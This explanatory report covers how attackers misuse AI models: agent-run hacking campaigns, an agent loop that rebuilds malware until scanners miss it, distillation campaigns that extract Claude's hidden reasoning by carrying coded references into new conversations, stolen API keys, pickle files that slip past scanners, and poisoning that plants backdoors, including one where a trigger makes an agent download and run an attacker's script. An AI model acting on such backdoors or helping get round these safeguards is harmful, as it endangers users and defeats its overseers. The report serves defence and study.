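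MITRE ATT&CK had no category for an agent that links the stages of an attack by itself. It now has an entry for the campaign, which mentions the small tasks and false identities, and Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE. Anthropic is also developing detectors for long sequences of autonomous actions and for agents that decide where to go next inside a network.

### Agents that rebuild malware

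GTG-1002 relied mostly on existing tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that also used agents to keep its own tools working. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says the evidence is consistent with public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and email records from at least eight organisations.

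GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products recognised the group's malware. If any did, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and tested it again until none did. Security companies have long slowed attackers down by adding the signature of each new malicious program to their products, because somebody then has to rewrite the program. GTG-20006 gave that work to agents, and its human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. If defenders rely only on signatures, each new one may protect them for a much shorter time.

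The operation was less autonomous than this suggests, because people still chose each target. Anthropic also warns that autonomy and harm are separate matters. In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a person directed every step. This qualifies the June study's emphasis on how attackers organise their agents, since a detector tuned to autonomous behaviour could miss a skilled person who uses Claude one step at a time.

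Much smaller groups now work in similar ways. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The activist used stolen access keys, so an investigator reading an account's history would find the malicious requests mixed with those of the key's real owner.

### Whether attackers or detectors changed

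According to Guru and colleagues, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The mix of techniques also shifted towards work inside victims' networks. Searches for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

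The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. In principle, better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 higher-risk ones use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of the low-risk group and 10% of the higher-risk group, or 200 and 100 accounts, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, a new detector lets Anthropic catch 25% of the higher-risk group, while it still catches 20% of the low-risk group. The banned accounts now include 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk ones, so the higher-risk share is 56%, although the attackers have not changed.

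These detection rates are invented, but Anthropic did improve its cyber classifiers after it discovered GTG-1002 around the middle of the study. If the company has kept the records from both halves, it could test the explanation by running the same detectors over all of them.

The study also covers only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned that year. The researchers chose these 832 because the records were detailed enough to match to ATT&CK. The sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never noticed and many who did little on any one account. The study therefore can't show what share of users are attackers (the base rate) or what share of attackers Anthropic catches (the detection rate), the two figures a defender would most like to know.

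Anthropic's own classifiers and investigators also produce much of the score, and the study does not test whether high-scoring accounts did more damage to their victims. Future studies risk circularity too, because Anthropic has extended its classifiers and probes to look for techniques associated with high scores. It will probably catch more accounts that use these techniques, even if the techniques become no more common.

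### Comparison with Google and OpenAI

Google has a useful independent source in Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates break-ins regardless of which AI model the attackers used. In a case from the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The chatbot managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, according to Help Net Security.

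As of September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. This is compatible with Anthropic's cases, in which people generally chose the victims and reviewed the results. By 16 November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google had seen one. An Israeli news report, ynet's *גוגל*, describes the main finding, a system called exploit_agent that Russian-speaking attackers apparently operated. Without human involvement, the system compared software before and after security updates to work out what the updates had fixed, wrote attacks on those weaknesses and launched them against French websites.

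Google's evidence supports Anthropic's view that attackers are giving agents more of the work. It cannot confirm the size of the increase from 33% to 56%, because Google did not score the same accounts.

OpenAI's reports are harder to compare. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company said in October 2025 it had seen no evidence of attackers using its models to create new offensive capabilities. GTG-1002 fits that description fairly well, since it used familiar methods with much less human labour. OpenAI's 2026 reports have mostly covered fraud and propaganda. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia, whose Chinese-speaking managers used ChatGPT to translate messages to their workers and to estimate how much money each victim would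 pay. A detector designed to look for malware would not flag such an account.

### Verified access for security professionals

Many people break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Some are penetration testers hired to find weaknesses before criminals do, and others are researchers who report flaws for rewards. They scan networks, write exploits and test stolen passwords, so their accounts can look much like those of the attackers in Anthropic's study.

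Security professionals can easily outnumber attackers. Suppose a company has a million active accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers and 1,000 to security professionals whose messages set off the detector just as often. With the six-flag threshold from the start of this section, the company would review about 94 attackers, 940 professionals and 560 other users, so only 6% of the reviewed accounts would belong to attackers. Raising the threshold would remove most of the other users but would not separate the professionals from the attackers.

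Verified access deals with this by asking professionals to identify themselves in advance. Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, on its most capable models. For riskier requests that both attackers and defenders make, it uses its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders continue their work. OpenAI expanded Daybreak, a programme for trusted defenders, in August and September 2026, according to its *Security* news page. If verification removed nine tenths of the professionals from the example's review queue, attackers' share of the reviewed accounts would double to about 13%.

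A user's unverified claim to have a legitimate reason for hacking is very weak evidence that they do. GTG-1002's operators pretended to work for security companies, and iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that some Gemini users posed as students in hacking competitions.

Checking somebody's identity helps, but does not establish what they intend to do. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have also collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. Another group in the report targeted about fifty organisations and included two computing students in China. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security at another. Either student might have passed a check of professional background. A stricter programme could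 also ask for the system owner's permission for each test, but this would slow legitimate work, particularly during an emergency.

### The privacy cost

Investigating an account requires examining what its user wrote. In the example without verification, the queue would contain the conversations of about 1,500 harmless people. At 200 messages each, that is 300,000 messages, many of which could include business secrets or personal problems. Verification would reduce the number of messages to about 130,000, but the professionals would have to give the company more information about themselves.

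A company can limit how much of a user's conversations its staff read by having a model summarise them first. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the records of the GTG-1002 campaign. Summaries still intrude on users' privacy, because the company has to keep and process the conversations. A reviewer who sees only a summary may also miss the detail that would clear an innocent user.

The threat reports show how much a company can learn about a person. Anthropic's September report includes operators' online nicknames, the two students' subject and province, and one student's employment history. Companies may have good reason to publish or share such details about attackers, but investigating a wrongly suspected user in the same way could do serious harm, especially if the company passed its findings to the police.

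Anthropic was more cautious in the biology cases in the same report. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not claim that the scientists intended harm. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, said Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to weaponize the chikungunya research in the blocked grant application.

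## Copying a model through its own interface: the distillation campaigns of 2026

Investigators can often tell from one account's history that its user is a criminal, but it is much harder to tell that a user is copying a model, because the messages may be only maths problems and requests for working code. In February and September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers, mostly obtained through accounts with false identities.

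### How distillation works

A developer collects a large set of questions, sends them to a strong model (the teacher) and saves the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model (the student) to write the same answers. For each question x and saved answer y, the student pays a penalty:

penalty = − sum over all tokens t of log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. With natural logarithms, a token the student assigned a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one it assigned 10% adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total penalty. AI companies routinely use this method on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

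The student learns more if the saved text includes the teacher's reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer. With a hard maths problem, for example, the student can then learn the method as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or generate new tasks for it to practise on.

Distillation attacks can rely entirely on permitted questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt, based on real traffic, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

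### The campaigns

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies usually get it through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. In February, Anthropic attributed to three companies more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report described other, much larger campaigns.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
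|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Better training data from its own users' sessions |
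| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces and the grading of answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |

The Alibaba figure is more than five times the one Anthropic gave in June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic told two US senators then of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million more followed in the eight weeks to the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, which is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million in the September report. The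 account numbers are harder to reconcile because the September report describes a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts but gives no size for the second, which Alibaba turned to after Anthropic banned the first.

An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

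Other US companies have reported similar attempts. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, and Just Security reports that Google saw such attacks increase over the preceding year. OpenAI has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

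On 8 September, three US security agencies published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and says they copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic did not accuse StepFun, but it did accuse Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the advisory does not mention.

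### Linking the accounts

Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each, which a busy coding agent could plausibly send. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. Any per-account limit low enough to catch that would also have caught most of Anthropic's customers.

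Defenders therefore look for features that accounts share. DeepSeek's accounts in the February case had shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was dividing the work between them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, such as similar registration details, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

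Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. If they are independent, Bayes' theorem allows an investigator to multiply them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each r is how many times more common a sign is among pairs of accounts with the same operator than among unrelated pairs. Suppose the odds that two random accounts have the same operator are one to a million, and r is 10,000 for a shared payment card, 50 for matching hours of activity and 100 for a matching prompt template. For a pair with all three signs, the odds become 50 to 1.

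These figures are invented, and the signs are probably not fully independent. More importantly, 300 programmers at an honest company may also share a payment card, working hours and a prompt template. Linking accounts can establish that one organisation controls them, but the investigator still has to work out what that organisation is doing.

Linking accounts to each other does not identify the company behind them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To attribute a campaign, Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata, and sometimes checked its findings with other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles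 of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Repetitive prompts are a less useful sign of distillation when the questions come from real people. DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded selected customers' requests to Claude, and Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations. These requests were varied because different customers wrote them. They also contained private material, including working credentials for a Russian government database, and the customers did not know it was going to an American company.

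SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries between users and Claude. Anthropic could have detected only ordinary use of a proxy service, because the sale happened later and elsewhere. But SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic found out.

### Requests for reasoning traces

A request for hidden reasoning is a more direct sign, because most customers need only the answer. In the February case, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning into the visible reply by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Anthropic has built classifiers to look for such requests, but a teacher or programmer may also ask for every step.

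Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful than the full trace for training a student model. It also returns a coded reference to the full trace so that it can continue the reasoning in a later request. Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could carry a reference into a new conversation and get Claude to turn it back into text. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its programming interface (API) from altering the material before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, a common step in attempts to expose the reasoning.

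One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Claude rejected most of them, and the company built a larger campaign from the few that worked. A burst of failed attempts like this gives the defender a chance to act before the main campaign.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders cannot examine the account records and request data behind that judgement. The government's advisory is only partly independent confirmation because, as SecureWorld notes, it draws partly on industry disclosures. The advisory also covers copying from other American companies' models. It describes the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in it of state direction.

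The accounts also differ on which Claude models Moonshot used. According to SecureWorld, the advisory accuses Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's section on Moonshot, published two days later, describes requests that went mostly to Opus models and does not mention Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported on 23 July that researchers saw no public evidence for the claim and that some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Fable 5 had by then been on public sale for less than four weeks in total, because it was withdrawn in June. This would have left Moonshot little time to use it, though perhaps enough for a late stage of training.

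Outsiders can look for signs of distillation by asking finished models about their identity. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This suggests that the models learned from text written by American models, but they could have picked it up from the public web, where such text is common. So the answers don't prove that a company ran a secret campaign, and they are even weaker evidence of how much a model's ability depends on copied data. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report gives no measurements.

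The accused companies have said little. *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, from NDTV Profit, reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests made outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. His quoted remarks do not address the alleged false accounts.

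Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the September report, and cheap rivals could reduce the value of those shares. It has also asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs and tighten controls on chips. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. These interests are a reason to want outside confirmation, especially of the claim that Chinese progress depends heavily on copying. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the accounts existed, since Anthropic gives specific numbers and dates that the accused companies could dispute.

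### What the countermeasures cost honest users

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting against them, because the operator of a proxy service can quickly replace accounts that are banned one at a time. It also requires some users to prove their identity and has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers often exploited. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against giving customers easy access.

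Distillers use many accounts, so they are easier to find than rarer attackers, but false alarms remain a problem. If 5,000 of the million accounts at the previous section's company belonged to distillers, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate would flag 4,500 distiller accounts and nearly 5,000 honest ones. Many of the flagged honest accounts would probably belong to the company's heaviest users, such as businesses that process documents in bulk or researchers who run the same test thousands of times.

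The advisory also recommends secretly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning, while telling legitimate researchers about such changes. The secrecy is meant to keep distillers from switching to another account. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. Unlike a customer who is wrongly banned, this one would not know to complain. The advisory reports that distillers run quality checks to detect countermeasures, so they might notice the change sooner than an honest customer would.

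Restrictions on what a model reveals affect all its users. A developer who wants to know why an agent made a mistake learns less from a summary than from the full reasoning. Strong safeguards can also shift copying to other models. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It turned to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade that model's answers.

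### Stolen keys

An attacker can avoid opening accounts by stealing an API key, the credential that identifies a customer's software to an AI company. The requests then appear to come from an established customer, who also pays for them. Researchers at Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*.

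In October and early November 2026, attackers went after companies that store many customers' keys. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in that period. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group. At Railway, which hosts customers' applications, an intruder searched a database for settings whose names matched AI companies' keys. The stolen keys led to an estimated $740,000 of unauthorised use, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

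Wiz followed two stolen keys after one of these breaches. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested keys from several organisations with a single request from a home internet address. The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, traffic jumped to about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, more than 5,000 times the previous daily rate. Heavy use of the second key began after seven days, when one address made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours.

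A spending limit or an alarm on sudden increases would catch the later stage. The first test is much harder to notice, because each victim sees only its own traffic. An AI company that serves several of the victims could see one address trying all their keys and warn them days before the expensive use begins.

An attacker who steals a key to use the model, rather than to resell access, may never cause a spike in usage. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe another company's systems and work on a shop for stolen payment cards. The key's owner had presumably given Anthropic no reason for suspicion, so a detector that relied on the account's good history would have missed the misuse. The content of the requests and any difference from the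 owner's usual work were better clues.

Much of the stolen access goes to resellers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, which sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers believe it can profit only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

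Some of these calls may be used for distillation. Railway suspects that someone sold its customers' keys for that purpose, and OpenCode, a coding tool that lost users' keys on 16 October, called its breach a distillation attack, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Heavy traffic doesn't prove distillation, because a reseller with thousands of subscribers produces it too. A reseller can also save its subscribers' conversations and sell them to an AI developer, so the same stolen call may be used for both resale and distillation.

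Victims are not guaranteed refunds. After the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began refunding customers, OpenAI reviewed claims individually, and OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, kept to its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover what the AI providers would not. Customers can limit the damage by using a separate key for each project and setting a spending limit with the provider, though a limit high enough for a busy project would not have stopped the attacker who used one key quietly for three weeks.

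## Model files and training data that carry an attack

The attacks described so far target AI systems while they are running, but an attacker can also reach developers through the model files and training data they build with. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest public store of models, which hosts millions of them. Developers can remove malicious code from a model file by converting it to a different format, but they have no comparable way to remove a backdoor from the model's parameters.

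### Why loading a model file can run code

In a computer's memory, a model is a collection of objects in the programming language Python, mostly large tables of parameters. To share the model, a developer has to turn those objects into a file from which another computer can rebuild them. Python's built-in tool for this is called pickle.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order. Some create simple values such as numbers or lists, and others import a Python function by name and call it, because complex objects often need a function to rebuild them. Pickle places almost no limit on which function a file can name. If an attacker names one that runs operating system commands, the attacker's commands run as soon as somebody loads the file, before anyone uses the model.

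*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have publicised this danger since 2011. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face that stole credentials, collected details of the victim's computer or gave an attacker remote control of it.

### What scanners look for and what they miss

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the functions they name against a list. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file whenever someone changes a repository, the folder for a project's files. It uses PickleScan for pickle files. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the site usually warns users about a suspicious model but leaves it available.

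A list of forbidden functions must name every function that could do harm, and each library a developer installs adds more functions. An attacker can use a harmful function that is missing from the list, or call a forbidden one indirectly through permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues built one model for each method, and the models got past two leading scanners.

Scanners also fail when they read a file differently from the software that loads it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested three scanners on pickle files inside packaging that AI software could open, and none of the scanners could examine the files. PickleScan has also had several flaws. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* disclosed three critical ones in December 2025, Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-53875* records another from 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-10155 Detail*,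 one flaw let a malicious file through if it had a misleading extension, and JFrog rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

A list of allowed functions is safer because the loading software blocks everything else. PyTorch, the main software library for developing models, now uses such a list by default. But Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch's list would block. Some libraries turn off the protection so that their models will load. PickleBall instead analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

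Scanners also raise many false alarms, since harmless models sometimes use functions that an attacker could abuse. PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, simulates the loading process and checks what each function is used for. It caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The malicious models represented attacks the researchers already knew about, so DITTO may miss some new ones. If one model in 10,000 were malicious, about one in 70 of DITTO's alarms would be real. At a 25% false alarm rate, about one alarm in 2,500 would be real.

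### How many models are unsafe

Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face, has published the largest count. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, about 3.7% of the repositories were affected. The total includes merely suspicious files as well as dangerous ones, so it is not a count of attacks.

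Protect AI reported finding 3,354 models with malicious code between August 2023 and January 2024, according to Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024). Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Protect AI published these figures on the day it launched a competing scanner.

A more recent sample suggests that real attacks are rare among popular models. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from new repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The site labelled 66% of the files safe, 34% as needing caution and 21 files (0.2%) unsafe. The researchers classed all 21 as harmless. Malicious uploads may rarely become popular enough to be sampled, so the share of malicious models on the whole site remains unknown.

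Unsafe formats are becoming less common in new models. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later survey left out older repositories, many of which people still download, so the two percentages do not measure a fall across the whole site. Some new pickle files are also very widely used. The most popular one in the later survey, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

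### Storing only the numbers

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the model's parameters and a description of how to arrange them. It has no instruction for calling a function, so scanning it does not depend on guessing which functions are dangerous. A developer who has only a pickle file can load it once on an isolated computer, save the parameters as safetensors and delete the original.

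Safetensors protects only people who use it. Developers often leave the old pickle file in the repository after converting a model, and other software may still load it. Attackers can also target the conversion process. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company HiddenLayer showed an attacker could impersonate Hugging Face's conversion service and propose changes to other people's models. Safetensors also doesn't stop code that arrives by another route, such as a malicious software package or the dataset that ran code on Hugging Face's servers in one of the incidents disclosed in July 2026.

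### The 250-document experiment

Converting a model to safetensors copies its parameters exactly, including any backdoor in them. An attacker who has no access to the model or its files can still plant a backdoor through data poisoning, by publishing text that a developer later collects from the web as training data.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that contradicted researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

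Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The main runs used a standard ratio of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained three models for each combination.

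Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the association would write gibberish whenever it met the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum over n tokens of log p(token))

Here p is the probability the model gives each token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

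With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 the attack failed in all of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

In fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. This backdoor is more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, but the attacker would need access to fine-tuning data, which companies usually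 select more carefully than web pages.

The main result is narrower than the headline number suggests. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. The largest model was small by current standards, and the study did not test whether the backdoor survived the later training that a commercial model receives. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean text. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a company's training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

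### Poisoning an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a much more harmful behaviour. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the backdoored agent encountered its trigger, it issued a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time.

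The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear in the victim's own request. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned.

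| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts produces high percentages. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. But an agent may encounter the same file path many times a day, and the attacker needs only one success.

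A poisoning rate of 0.1% also means far more than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. They trained one model at that level and did not test the more effective file path. The 250-document figure therefore seems specific to a simple behaviour, and harmful actions may require many more documents.

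Evidence on larger models is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor became more effective as models grew, though their largest had 4 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poisoned public discussions that made models prefer one named thing over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Later training may erase a general preference more easily than a response to a rare trigger, because clean examples don't contain the trigger. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

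### Searching a model for a backdoor

Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a tester happens to use its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Microsoft researchers (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026), describes a more systematic method. The method works because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner picks out fragments that recur in these texts, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and measures what changes. One sign of a trigger is a collapse in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

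entropy = − sum over all possible tokens of p × log p

Entropy, measured with natural logarithms, is 6.9 for a model choosing between 1,000 equally likely tokens and 0 for a model that is certain of the next token. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes the entropy towards 0. The scanner also checks whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and whether the model's answers differ sharply from its usual ones. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

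The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, where the output varies.

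Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends using it as one defence among several. The scanner also fails if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in its own backdoored model.

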